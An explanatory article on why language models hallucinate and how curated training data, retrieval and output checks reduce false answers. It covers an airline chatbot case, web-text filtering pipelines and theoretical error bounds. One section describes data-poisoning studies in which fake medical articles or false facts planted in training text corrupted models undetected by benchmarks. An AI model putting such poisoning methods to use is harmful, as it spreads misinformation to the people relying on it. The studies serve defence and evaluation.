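# Preventing AI hallucinations with curated training data and output checks

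## What counts as a hallucination and where wrong answers come from

A hallucination is a plausible but false or unsupported statement that an AI system presents as fact. Researchers mostly use the word for large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which write text by predicting one word or piece of a word after another. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) asked three popular chatbots what the letters PGGB stand for. The chatbots answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", the name of an investment fund, and "Perfect Guard Group Buy", all of which were wrong. None abstained, the researchers' term for saying "I don't know" or declining to answer instead of guessing.

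In a commercial product, an answer like that can cost money. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that a passenger who had already travelled could still apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to an Air Canada page that ruled out applications after travel. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered the airline to pay C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees. The airline did not explain to the tribunal how the chatbot worked. The chatbot may have copied an old page, misstated a current one or invented a rule, and each of those faults needs a different fix.

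Developers try to keep such answers from users in two main ways. They curate data, which means selecting, filtering, correcting, weighting and documenting the data a model learns from or looks up. They also use output guardrails, which check the model's answer before the user sees it and can pass, change or block it.

### Four wrong answers from one airline assistant

Take a fictional airline whose website has an assistant that answers customers from the airline's own pages, using a language model bought from an AI company. The current rule allows refund requests within 30 days. The assistant can go wrong in four ways:

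- It answers "60 days", because an outdated page with the old limit is still in the collection.
- It answers "45 days", although the page it retrieved gives 30.
- It answers "14 days", because it retrieved the page for another fare.
- Asked about refunds for a pet's ticket, it states a rule that no page covers.

The 60-day answer is a source error, in which the system repeats a false or outdated statement from its training data or documents. Apart from the bad page, the system worked as designed. *Rethinking Knowledge Retrieval for Generation* (2026), a survey of systems that answer from documents, describes how outdated or irrelevant material carries through to the reply and makes it seem factual when it isn't. That description also fits the 14-day answer. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) addresses errors like the 45-day answer, where a date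 or figure appears in the answer but not in the document, and the surrounding text gives no sign of the error.

*When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (Commey, 2026) contains a close parallel to the pet rule. A customer asks whether a software company's Business plan includes single sign-on. The retrieved page lists only shared workspaces and priority support, but the assistant answers yes.

### Grounded versus factually correct

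A statement is grounded if the documents the model received support it, whether or not those documents are true. It is factually correct if it is true of the world, whether or not the documents mention it. (Many papers write "faithful" for grounded and "factual" for factually correct.) All four combinations occur:

| | Factually correct | Factually wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Grounded** | The current page gives 30 days; the answer is "30 days". | An outdated page gives 60 days; the answer is "60 days". |
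| **Not grounded** | The retrieved page covers only baggage; the answer is "30 days" anyway. | The retrieved page gives 30 days; the answer is "45 days". |

An answer that the source doesn't support is a problem even when it is correct, because the reader can't check it against the source and the model's memory will sometimes be wrong. In Commey's example, a model receives a biography of Shakespeare that mentions only *Hamlet*, and answers that Shakespeare wrote *Romeo and Juliet*. At the airline, a model that answered "30 days" from memory would probably still give that answer after the airline changed its rule to 21. Strong models also answer from memory. In tests on scientific questions, *DS@GT ARC at LongEval* (2026) found that leading models, left unconstrained, generally scored better on standard measures of answer quality, and traced the advantage to memory rather than the retrieved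 text.

It is easy to produce grounded but false answers on purpose. *A Glitch in the Matrix?* (2023) used prompts whose text implied something untrue, such as that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, so that the grounded answer was always false. Most benchmarks (standard test sets) for systems that answer from documents measure groundedness, as *Faithfulness-Aware Uncertainty Quantification for Fact-Checking the Output of Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) points out. An assistant that repeated the 60-day page to every customer could get full marks on such a test, so anyone reading a vendor's accuracy figures needs to know whether the vendor measured groundedness or truth.

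Two of the airline's errors fit the table less neatly. The retrieved page supports "14 days", but for a different fare. An answer that names that fare is grounded and true but doesn't help this customer, and one that omits the fare is grounded only if the page is read carelessly. The pet rule has no support in the pages, but they aren't enough to prove it false, because the airline's staff might follow an unwritten rule like this. The definition of hallucination therefore includes unsupported statements as well as false ones.

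### Whether a repeated source error counts

Researchers disagree about whether a false answer that matches the training data is a hallucination. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) reserves the word for output that is inconsistent with the model's training data or with the input. In its example, a model whose training data ends in September 2023 says that the latest Summer Olympics were in Tokyo. That is false after the 2024 Paris Games, but *HalluLens* does not count it as a hallucination because it matches the training data. The paper defines the term this way for practical reasons: judging truth requires an outside authority, which can be hard to agree on, and a model that learns to abstain does not gain any facts by doing so. *HALoGEN* (Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues, 2025) instead measures answers against established knowledge. Its Type B hallucinations are errors where the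 incorrect fact was in the training data or the model took a fact out of context.

The two sides disagree partly because they compare the answer with different things. In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) imagine a model that reads "Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street" and then answers that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. A researcher who works on summaries might call that answer a hallucination because it contradicts the text, while one who works on general questions might not, because it is true. The paper proposes that anyone who uses the word should first specify the reference world that determines what is true, the part of it the model can see, and which source takes priority when two conflict.

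For the airline, the sensible reference world is the set of fare rules in force today, although the model has access only to the web pages. By that standard, "60 days" is false. If the airline treated its pages as the truth, the same answer would count as correct. The definition used here includes errors repeated from a source because they still mislead customers. Someone who relies on this answer and waits until day 50 loses the refund.

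### From pretraining to the customer

A customer asks how long there is to request a refund. Much of what decides the answer happened months earlier, at another company.

**Pretraining.** An AI company first trains the model to predict text from a very large collection, which the company chooses and filters. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The collection probably includes refund pages from many airlines and many years, so "14 days", "60 days" and "90 days" are all plausible ways to continue the same sort of sentence. A model trained on false text can repeat it, but Kalai and colleagues proved that some false answers would remain even if the text had no errors.

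Ravichander and colleagues tried to find out how often wrong answers come from bad training text. They searched large public text collections for errors that older models had made. For most of those models, the collections were substitutes for training data that the developers had not published. The results varied a good deal by subject. When models wrote code that called on software packages missing from the official index, many of the package names were already in the text (21 of 29 for one model and 13 of 25 for GPT-4). Some were the names of files private to one programmer's project, which are valid only within that project. But when models gave the wrong college for a US senator, the right college was commonly in the text too. Better filtering might have prevented some of the package errors, but it would have done little to prevent the errors about senators.

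**Fine-tuning.** The AI company then trains the model further on a smaller set of chosen examples that shape how it answers, including whether it abstains when it lacks the information to answer. Kalai and colleagues found that most popular tests score "I don't know" the same as a wrong answer, so a developer who selects for high scores ends up with a model that guesses. Some AI companies let buyers fine-tune a copy, but the airline would be adding to the training the developer had already done.

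**Retrieval.** The assistant now searches the airline's pages and adds the few that best match the question to the model's input, beside the question. This is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), and the pages are the source documents. *Theoretical Foundations and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2025) explains that developers can add RAG to a model that wasn't trained for retrieval. This makes it available to a company that only buys access to a model. The airline controls this stage, because its staff decide which pages go in, who updates them and when old ones come out. The 60-day answer starts here because nobody removed an old page, and the 14-day answer starts here because the search matched the wrong fare.

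Retrieval reduces hallucinations, but by less than some vendors have suggested. *SoK* (2026), a review of retrieval systems, cites a study in which legal research tools hallucinated at rates of up to 33% even with retrieved material. This happens when the retrieved passages are on the right topic but lack the fact needed, or when documents contradict each other, such as an airline's old and new refund pages that are both still online.

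**Generation.** The model writes the reply from the question, the pages and what it learned in training. The 45-day answer and the pet rule both arise at this step. The evidence suggests that models mishandle a correct text more often than they add something from outside it, at least in summaries. Ravichander and colleagues examined 100 hallucinated statements in summaries by the better-performing models they tested and found that 83% came from processing the supplied text wrongly and 17% from adding outside material. Those models are now old, so the split may have changed.

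The source of errors also depends on the task. *HalluGuard* (Zeng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) separates errors caused by flawed or missing knowledge from reasoning errors that arise while the model is writing. It attributes 88.9% of 3,499 errors on an instruction-following test to reasoning, and about 98% on a mathematics test. Neither test resembles looking up a refund rule, where I expect missing and outdated facts to cause a larger share of errors.

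The AI company and the airline each control part of generation. The company made the model, while the airline chooses which model to buy and writes its standing instructions, known as the prompt. Instructions can prevent wrong answers. In Commey's single sign-on example, the model correctly refuses to answer, instead of giving a false yes, when told to use only the sources, cite them and otherwise reply "I don't know". But instructions can also make results worse. When Commey added a set of generic rules to the prompt of Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model, the number of document-based test cases it passed fell from 26 of 30 to 9 of 30.

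The airline can run checks, called output guardrails, on a reply before it reaches the customer. A reasonableness rule tests the answer against fixed limits, such as a list of permitted refund periods. A groundedness check tests whether the retrieved pages support each claim. The airline decides which checks to run and what happens to an answer that fails, even if it buys the software from another company.

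The customer sees only the chatbot's reply and acts on it. Air Canada argued that Moffatt could have found the right rule elsewhere on its website, but the tribunal said the airline had not explained why customers should have to check one part of its site against another. The airline learned of the error from Moffatt's complaint. After Moffatt sent a screenshot in February 2023, a representative admitted that the chatbot's words were misleading and noted the problem so that the company could update the chatbot.

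A company that buys a model usually controls only the prompt, the documents and the guardrails. It cannot inspect or correct the pretraining text.

### Where the two strategies act

AI companies improve the data for pretraining and fine-tuning, and the airline improves the source documents, before the model writes anything. Output checks run after the model writes an answer and before the customer sees it. *Hallucinations in LLMs* (Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur, 2026), a survey, makes a similar distinction, classing changes to data or training as prevention and work on finished outputs as detection or mitigation.

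At the airline, deleting the outdated page removes the source of the 60-day answer, and writing a page on pet refunds fills the gap where the assistant made up a rule. Neither step fixes the 45-day answer, because the page it came from was already correct. Output checks can also miss errors, because a check that only compares answers with documents will pass "60 days" as long as the outdated page remains.

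## Filtering false statements out of pretraining text

Unlike most AI companies, the Allen Institute for AI publishes the text it uses for pretraining. *Olmo 3* (2025), its paper on the language models of that name, describes a process that cut 252.6 billion captured web pages to the 3.15 billion used for training, about 1 in 80, without any step that tests whether a statement is true.

### From web archive to training mix

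The table follows the web pages through the process. The first seven rows give shares of the original pages, and the last four give shares of whatever reached that step.

| Step | What it removes | Share removed | Pages left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web address | Spam and adult sites | 0.9% | |
| Length | Very short and very long pages | 40.4% | |
| Symbols | Pages with too few letters | 22.1% | |
| Repetition | Pages that repeat themselves | 12.5% | |
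| Boilerplate | Pages with little left once lines like "items in cart" go | 2.8% | |
| Language | Pages that a classifier doesn't recognise as English | 2.4% | |
| Sentence rules | Pages with many odd sentences, such as ones full of capitals | 3.7% | 38.7 billion |
| Exact duplicates | All copies but one | 67% | 12.8 billion |
| Near-duplicates | All versions but the latest | 23% | 9.8 billion |
| Repeated passages | Long strings that recur across pages | 14% of the text | 9.7 billion |
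| Quality cut and weighting | Low-scoring pages and over-represented topics | 67% | 3.15 billion |

The institute first chose its sources. Pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive, make up 76.1% of the final mix and were captured between mid-2013 and late 2024. Academic PDFs make up 13.6%. Wikipedia, where volunteers correct each other's mistakes, and its sister project Wikibooks together make up 0.04%.

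Filtering lets a developer most directly favour text that somebody has already checked. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) sorted the parts of The Pile, an older public collection, by whether anyone moderates what goes in. They counted PubMed's research papers and European Parliament records as stable, and Common Crawl, GitHub and Hacker News as vulnerable to false uploads. A stable source can still be wrong. Project Gutenberg's books, all published before 1919, count as stable because nobody can tamper with them now, but some may contain outdated medicine. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) describes a collection limited to public-domain and openly licensed text, which helps with copyright but does not specifically improve accuracy.

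Next, software extracts the text from each file. For PDFs, an AI model often transcribes an image of each page, and that model can hallucinate too. Reflection, the company that built the Beam model, found that its transcription model sometimes produced text for empty pages (*Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026). The company now checks each page image for print, which catches 96.5% of blank or badly faded pages, and drops any document whose average transcription confidence is below 0.8.

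The rule-based filters quickly test a page's form, such as its length and how much text it repeats. In Olmo 3, they removed 85% of the web pages, and the whole pass cost about $11,300 in computing. A page of false medical advice gets through if it is of ordinary length and in normal English.

When the institute removes near-duplicate pages, it keeps the one captured later. If an airline changes "60" to "30" on its refund page, for example, this rule can remove the outdated version. But the institute looks for near-duplicates only within each of 32 batches, so both versions remain if they are in different batches. Deduplication also reduces thousands of word-for-word copies to one, whether they repeat a rumour or a correct statement. The choice of which exact copy to keep is arbitrary, so a health agency's leaflet may be recorded under the address of a site that copied it.

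The institute then scores every remaining page for quality, sorts the pages into 24 topics, drops the lowest-scoring 40% in each topic and repeats the best pages up to seven times. To set each topic's share, it trained many tiny models on different mixtures and used their results to pick the mixture it expected to do best on benchmarks. That mixture has a larger share of science and software than the web does.

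The last job is record-keeping. Because the institute publishes its data, anyone who finds a wrong answer can search for the page it came from, which Ravichander and colleagues could not do for most of the models they studied. *OPEN-1B* (2026) describes a small model for which a single starting number determines the sequence of training text, so an auditor can reconstruct what the model was trained on at each point. However, its developers used public collections without any further quality filtering, so any false page that the publishers' filters missed is also in their data.

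### What a quality classifier recognises

A quality classifier is a small program that learns from a set of text labelled good and a set labelled bad, then scores new text by which set it resembles. For Olmo 3, the good set held answers from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum for simple explanations, and several collections of chatbot conversations and instructions. The bad set was a sample of ordinary web text. A high score therefore means that a page reads like a helpful explanation. Some of the chatbot answers in the good set probably contain hallucinations, but the classifier still learned to favour their style.

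A classifier of this kind will score the airline's two refund pages almost identically, because they share the same layout, grammar and tone and differ in one number. Likewise, a clear, well-organised textbook chapter that was right in 2013 and is wrong now will score about as well as it did then. A classifier trained to find educational material, such as the one behind the public collection FineWeb-Edu, has no extra information for detecting these errors.

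Classifiers also differ in what they rate as good writing. Reflection tested two popular ones on a small set of pages with clear-cut quality labels, chosen by hand to expose particular weaknesses. Each score is the chance that a classifier ranks a random good page above a random bad one, so random guessing would score 0.5. The classifier from DCLM, another public collection, scored 0.65, FineWeb-Edu's scored 0.52, and Reflection's own scored 0.91. On ordinary web pages, DCLM's scored 0.60, FineWeb-Edu's 0.66 and Reflection's 0.95, but the quality labels for those pages came from Reflection's own AI judge, whose labels had also been used to train Reflection's classifier.

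Reflection gave most weight to another test, which measured how much computing a model needs to reach a given accuracy at predicting web text it hasn't seen. On that test, its classifier was 1.35 times as efficient as DCLM's. This is a sensible way to choose data for a general model, but it barely measures truth, because predicting web text well includes predicting its mistakes.

### What filtering throws away

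Filters remove accurate text along with bad text. Reflection found that a standard set of rules would have deleted 80–88% of the text in the mathematics, code and science web pages it had decided to keep. That is about 1.8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), or 13% of the distinct text in its collection. It now separates technical pages early and filters each subject by its own rules.

Filtering puts numerical facts at particular risk. The Olmo 3 pipeline deletes lines with too many digits from web pages and drops PDFs that are more than 30% tables or 20% numbers. Much of that text is surely junk, but these rules can also remove fare tables and lists of drug doses. A model trained without such a table has to get the number from a less reliable source or guess. Aggressive filtering can also remove the few pages that mention a rare fact.

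Filtering probably also removes text written in dialect. The Olmo 3 language filter keeps a page only if a classifier is at least 65% confident that it is English, and heavy dialect spelling may push a page below that. The remaining pages go through a quality classifier that learned what good writing is largely from chatbots, which mostly write standard English. The institute reports removals by rule, not by variety of English, so its figures don't show how much dialect text is lost. Speakers of a less common variety may need their own dataset. *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026) describes one for European Portuguese, built from 71 collections in Portugal's web archive. It started from 3.4 billion documents that had passed an address filter and ended with 41 billion tokens, less than 1% the size of Olmo 3's mix.

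A classifier can also score minority viewpoints too low, because it can learn to treat an unusual subject as a sign of poor quality. For this reason, Reflection included well-written pages on taboo subjects in its hand-picked test. The Allen Institute ranks pages within each topic, which keeps the filter from removing a whole subject, but pages that take an unpopular position on that subject can still score badly.

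Some developers accept noisier text to reduce this bias. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes cleaning most of the training text with simple rules to avoid importing a model's preferences. The Common Pile's developers used a quality classifier on web text but set its threshold so low that it removed only the noisiest pages. Both choices probably also let more false statements through.

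### Fact-checking trillions of words

A person checking one page a second without sleeping would need a century to get through the 3.15 billion web pages in Olmo 3's training mix, but an AI model could do it much faster. The Allen Institute has already used Gemma 3 12B to check the first page of each of about 156 million PDFs for personal information, and removed 4.9% of the documents as a result. At ten cents per million tokens, running a model over the whole deduplicated web pool of 8.14 trillion tokens would cost about $800,000, a tiny fraction of what a leading system costs to develop.

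The harder part is deciding what is false. A model that checks pages learned mostly from similar pages, so it is likely to accept a widespread error and may reject a correct statement that few sites make. Many statements were true when written but are now out of date. The airline's 60-day rule was correct for years, so a page that gives it is still a good record of the old policy, even though it is wrong about the current one. A page that debunks a myth has to state the myth. Novels are full of false statements, but a model needs them to learn how people write.

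Checking is more practical in a field that has an agreed body of reference knowledge, and medicine is the best-studied case.

### Small doses of medical misinformation

Alber and colleagues trained language models from scratch on The Pile, replacing a small part of the text with fake medical articles. Their main models had 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and were each trained on 31.4 billion tokens. One was a clean baseline. In six others, fake articles on general medicine, medications or neurosurgery made up 0.5% or 1.0% of the training text. The researchers also trained 4-billion-parameter models on 104.7 billion tokens, and ran separate experiments on vaccines with smaller proportions of fake text. They then gave the models plain openings to complete, such as the name of a treatment followed by "risks", and reviewed hundreds of the resulting passages.

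The lowest dose was 0.001% of the training text, or about a million tokens for the larger models. At that dose, harmful passages rose by 4.8%, according to *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a later article on medical uses of language models. The increase is modest, but the dose was only one token in 100,000. The fake articles were meant to read like real research, so a quality classifier would probably have failed to filter them out.

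Standard benchmarks did not reveal the damage. The affected models scored about as well as clean ones on tests that included MedQA, which uses questions from medical licensing exams, and PubMedQA, which has questions about research abstracts. One reason is that a broad exam contains few questions on the subjects the fake articles covered. Another is probably that models this small have little medical knowledge to lose. Even the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, trained on almost 190 times as much text as the 1.3-billion-parameter models, scores only 41.8% on MedQA. A strong model might show a larger drop, but that can't be relied on. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* concludes from this study that benchmark scores cannot be the main evidence that a medical model is safe.

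The researchers also built a screen that checks the models' output and leaves the training data unchanged. GPT-4 breaks a passage into simple claims of the form "drug, treats, disease". The screen then looks for each claim in a knowledge graph, a database of medical concepts and the relationships between them. A second model matches different names for the same thing. If the graph doesn't contain a claim, the screen flags the passage.

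Recall was 91.9%, so the screen caught more than nine in ten harmful passages. Its F1 score, which combines recall with precision (the share of flagged passages that really are harmful), was 85.7%. Together those figures imply a precision of about 80%, so roughly one flagged passage in five was harmless. (*Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* prints a precision of 81.3%, which doesn't fit the other two numbers.)

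The filter's accuracy depends heavily on the reference it checks statements against. The researchers chose a graph of 21,706 concepts and 416,302 relationships, which an algorithm extracted from PubMed. The filter will wrongly flag a new or obscure truth that isn't in the graph, and it will miss an error that entered the graph from PubMed. The researchers also tried a medical vocabulary database from the US National Institutes of Health, but it covered only about 11% of true statements and doesn't have a path even from appendicitis to appendectomy.

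### False facts and later decisions

Alber and colleagues judged what a model writes when someone raises the subject. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) asked whether a false fact also affects decisions that depend on it. They further trained each of eight existing models, with 0.5 billion to 48 billion parameters, on two versions of the same text. One version gave the true capitals of certain countries, and the other gave false ones, such as Berlin for France, in 1,000 statements per country.

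The truthful version serves as a control because any further training can make a model worse. One of the models, Qwen3.5-9B, lost 4.39 percentage points on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, after training on false capitals, but it lost nearly as much after training on the truthful version. The difference of 0.31 points is well within chance, so the drop is not evidence of damage from misinformation.

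In a direct comparison, the models trained on false statements preferred the false capital to the true one 95.8–100% of the time. The researchers then tested the models in a game. A board shows eight cities, and the model answers seven yes-or-no questions such as "Is the capital of France one of these four cities?" A fixed rule then picks the city that best fits the answers. After false training, the rule picked the false capital only 1.7–14.4 percentage points more often than after truthful training. Total errors rose by more than this. Gemma-2-9B's accuracy fell from 88.1% to 61.7%, and most of its additional errors were other cities, which the rule can pick when some answers fit the true capital and others fit the false one.

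A correct direct answer also didn't prove that a model was unharmed. At half the dose, two small models still ranked the true capital above the false one in 15 of 33 cases each. Those cases produced 26 of the 63 games in which one model's choice switched from the true capital to the false one, and 12 of 18 for the other model. Training had raised the false answer almost to the level of the true one, so a test that recorded only the higher-ranked answer showed nothing wrong.

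Tian and Rizoiu also used real misinformation. During Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, Facebook posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 arsonists. Legal action had been taken against 183 people, but police had charged only 24 with deliberately lighting fires. Models trained on the posts produced claims of arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers about the fires, compared with 3 of 36 for models trained on corrected posts and 1 of 36 for models trained on unrelated text. Only 7 of those 15 answers included the figure 183.

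Both the number and the word "arrested" in the story were false. When the researchers wrote passages that gave the correct figure of 24 but called it "arrests for arson", models trained on them still made the false claim in 58.3% of answers. A filter that compared numbers with the police record would have approved those passages.

Repairing a model afterwards was difficult. In one set of runs, poisoned models again preferred the right answer in at least 96.4% of direct comparisons after further training on the true capitals. But their accuracy in the game was 10.8%, slightly worse than picking a card at random. Models that had never seen the false statements scored 88.4% after the same corrective training.

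This is a good reason to remove false text before training, though the evidence is thin. It comes from three runs of one model, in which false statements had replaced the true ones. On the web, false statements usually appear alongside true ones. When the researchers trained models on both and then corrected them, game accuracy was 82.7%. The doses of false text were also far heavier than a filter would normally handle, and the models were trained on it after pretraining instead of during it.

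### Finding the documents that teach a fact

To remove a falsehood, a developer has to know which documents a model learns it from. *Rewriting History* (Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to test this. The method requires a model with published training data and saved copies from partway through pretraining.

The researchers pick facts that the model answers correctly at one of these points, for example that Paris is the capital of France. They search the text it was just trained on for documents that seem relevant, such as those that mention both "Paris" and "France". They edit or replace those documents so that the two names no longer appear together, then repeat that stretch of training from the earlier copy of the model. If the new model is worse at choosing Paris from a list, the original documents had helped to teach the fact.

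The results support the idea that models learn facts partly from names that appear together. But the documents the researchers identified did not fully explain what the models knew. For harder exam questions, the researchers also tried search methods that go beyond matching names, and these left some of the models' knowledge unexplained too. If models learn false facts the same way, deleting every page that plainly states a falsehood will weaken what a model learns of it but won't necessarily remove it. The model may still learn it from pages that only hint at it or that no search would connect with it.

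### Evidence that filtering improves accuracy

The direct way to show that a filter makes a model more accurate is to train two models that differ only in the filter and count how often each produces false statements. Developers often skip this comparison because training is expensive. The filters for *L20-Edu-135M* (2026), a very small model, kept 2.96 million of 9.65 million candidate records. The developers trained no model without the filters, so they did not claim that any filter improved the model.

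The Allen Institute trained 1-billion-parameter models on different selections of the same web text and measured how well each predicted the correct answers to test questions, with lower scores being better. On general questions, the model trained on the top 30% of pages by quality score scored 1.031. The model trained on only the top 5% did worse, at 1.065, although it did better in mathematics. Its training repeated the same pages about 11 times, which may partly explain the worse score. The best result, 1.000, came from keeping a wider range of pages and repeating the good ones more often.

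These tests measure something close to factual knowledge, and their results show that selecting data by quality can improve it. They don't measure how often a model makes something up when it lacks the answer, so a model's score could improve even if it still guessed every time.

The experiments with planted text show that false training documents cause false answers. Alber and colleagues found this effect when the false documents made up 0.001% of the training text. Removing documents that someone has identified as false should therefore prevent some errors. None of these experiments tested whether ordinary quality filters find such documents, and the way these filters work suggests that they would miss the well-written ones. Even a perfect filter would not prevent the errors that Kalai and colleagues showed can arise from error-free text.

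A buyer learns very little about a model's accuracy from hearing that it was trained on "high-quality, filtered data." The buyer can learn more by asking whether the developer can trace a wrong answer to its source, and whether it has compared false-answer rates on the buyer's subject with and without its filters.

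## Choosing training examples for facts the model cannot learn reliably

A model can invent answers even if every statement in its training text is true. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model at the time, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but Kalai's birthday is in autumn. A false web page could explain one of those dates but is unlikely to explain all three. More likely, the model had rarely or never seen the right date and had learned only to answer birthday questions with a date.

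Developers can choose which facts to train a model on and train it to abstain when asked about the rest. How much either approach can reduce errors depends on what causes them.

### Why true text still produces false answers

Kalai and colleagues published a proof in 2026 that links writing a valid statement to judging whether a given statement is valid. Writing is in a sense harder, because a model that writes only valid statements must in effect have judged the alternatives too.

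The proof starts with a finite set of plausible statements, each either valid or an error. "I don't know" counts as valid. The training text contains no errors. A pretrained model gives each statement a probability, and its error rate is the total probability it gives to errors.

The same model then takes a true-or-false test. Half the test statements come from the same source as the training text, and half are errors picked at random. The model marks a statement as valid if it would write that statement with a probability above a cut-off, which is 1 divided by the number of possible errors. Its misclassification rate is the share of the test that it marks wrongly. The theorem is:

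error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − (number of valid statements ÷ number of errors) − δ

The term, which is the number of valid replies divided by the number of wrong ones, is small whenever wrong replies far outnumber valid ones. A question about one person's birthday has two valid replies, the right date and "I don't know", and 364 wrong ones, so the term is 2 ÷ 364, or about 0.005.

The last term, δ (delta), measures how badly calibrated the model is. It is the gap between the total probability the model assigns to all statements above the cut-off and the share of the source text those statements make up.

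The factor of two comes from the design of the test. If the model marks an error as valid, it must write that error with a probability above the cut-off, but the error's share of the test is only half the cut-off. Each such mistake therefore adds at least twice as much to the model's error rate in writing as to its error rate in judging.

Suppose the model rejects valid statements that make up 10% of the source text, and so 5% of the test. A well-calibrated model also puts about 10% of its probability on statements below the cut-off. Nearly all of that 10% goes to errors, because valid statements are few and each one below the cut-off gets a tiny amount.

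The bound is low for spelling, which follows patterns a model can learn, but high for facts with no pattern, because a model that hasn't seen them can do little better than chance on the test.

### Birthdays that appear once

A model cannot work out a person's birthday from other facts about them, so it can only learn the date by reading it. Its error rate therefore depends on how many questions are about people whose birthdays the training text does not include. Kalai and colleagues estimate this with a method that goes back to Alan Turing and uses the facts that appear exactly once in that text.

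Suppose the training text contains 100 statements of birthdays, and 20 of them concern people whose birthday appears only once. If we remove one statement at random, there is a 20% chance that the other 99 don't cover that person. A new question drawn from the same source therefore has about a 20% chance of concerning someone the text never covered. The model can only guess that person's birthday, and a guess is right once in 365. If the model gives dates as often as the source text does, it will get about 20% of birthday questions wrong.

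The singleton rate is the share of training statements whose fact appears exactly once. Kalai and colleagues prove that, with at least 99% probability, the error rate is no lower than the singleton rate minus corrections for lucky guesses, calibration and chance variation in the training sample. With a singleton rate of 20%, perfect calibration and a billion birthday statements, the guaranteed minimum is 18.9%. With a million statements it is only 7.7%, because a smaller sample leaves more room for chance. They also prove that some calibrated method would get no more than about 20% wrong with a billion statements, so the 18.9% minimum is close to the lowest error rate a calibrated method can achieve.

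The unavoidable errors in this result are about people who never appear in the training data. We use the number of birthdays mentioned once only to estimate how many such people to expect. The model may remember many of the once-mentioned birthdays correctly.

The singleton rate doesn't explain every invented fact. It is near zero for country capitals, which models rarely get wrong. Books and articles also tend to appear in several places, such as a journal's site and the author's own page, but models have often made up references to them. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the cause may be the model itself, which stores titles less reliably than a database would.

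### Calibration and the option to abstain

The theorem applies to pretrained models mainly because pretraining makes them well calibrated. If a model gave too much or too little probability to the statements above the cut-off, scaling that probability down or up would improve its predictions of the training text, so training tends to make that correction.

The birthday result also assumes that people ask about each fact as often as the training source mentions it, that each question has one right answer written in one way, and that no fact helps predict another. Kalai and colleagues expect more errors, if anything, when the text contains mistakes, differs from real questions or states facts in several ways. They report that experiments by Miao and Kearns (2026) largely confirm the link between singletons, calibration and hallucination.

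Kalai and colleagues (2025) argue, against researchers who consider hallucination inevitable, that it is inevitable "only for base models", meaning models that have only been through pretraining. They point out that a system built from a calculator and a database of questions and answers would never hallucinate if it said "I don't know" to everything else. Fine-tuning can teach a language model to behave this way, but the model would then be badly calibrated in the theorem's sense, because it would abstain far more often than the text it learned from.

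Adding "I don't know" to the pretraining text is not enough, because the theorem already covers text with many abstentions. A calibrated model abstains about as often as the people who wrote its pretraining text. But they abstained when they didn't know something, and what they didn't know is a poor guide to what the model doesn't know.

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, ask whether a model could avoid hallucination simply by giving up calibration. They look instead at the probability a model gives to statements outside its training data, which they call innovation. A model that only repeats true training statements makes no errors, but once it produces new statements, some will almost certainly be false, and more training data alone will not fix that.

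The proof assumes that true statements are rare and that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. That is reasonable for birthdays, but not for facts a model can work out, such as a person's age in 2020 from their year of birth. For facts that can't be worked out, a developer has much the same choice as before: the model must have the fact, look it up or abstain.

### Limited memory for facts

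Guo and Li (2026) show in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* that errors can remain even if the training text covers every fact. In their setting, the model has read all the true statements of some kind, and everything else is false. It only has to recognise what it has read, but its memory for these facts is limited.

The model gives each statement a confidence score between 0 and 1. Guo and Li worked out which scores make the best use of a given amount of memory under log loss, a standard training measure that penalizes confident mistakes heavily. The best strategy gives every true statement the same high score. It gives most false statements a score of zero and the rest that same high score.

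The share of false statements with that high score depends only on the memory per fact. With *b* bits, it is 1 in 2<sup>*b*</sup>, or about 3% with five bits and 0.1% with ten. Each extra bit halves the share, but it never reaches zero. For example, 364 wrong dates are possible for each birthday, so with ten bits per person, the model would still give that high score to roughly one wrong date for every three people.

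A developer can't remove these errors by discarding low-confidence answers, because the errors get the same confidence scores as correct answers. Guo and Li also considered any system that only accepts or rejects each statement. Unless the model has more memory, such a system can accept fewer false statements only by rejecting more true ones.

Guo and Li tested the theory on tiny models with between 8,767 and 33,085 parameters, which learned to recognise 15,145 random strings of letters. These models did give some false strings the same high scores as true ones. They also fine-tuned the 2-billion-parameter Qwen3.5-2B on 10,000 random ID numbers or real book numbers (ISBNs). The model used 14–22% more memory than the theoretical minimum for the accuracy it reached. Pretraining helped it learn faster but did not noticeably improve the final trade-off between memory and accuracy.

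That experiment used LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original model unchanged. The added parameters stored only about 0.17–0.27 bits each, compared with about 2 bits per parameter in the tiny models. LoRA is therefore a poor way for a company to teach a model it has bought thousands of prices or part numbers. Retrieval avoids the problem because the facts stay in the documents.

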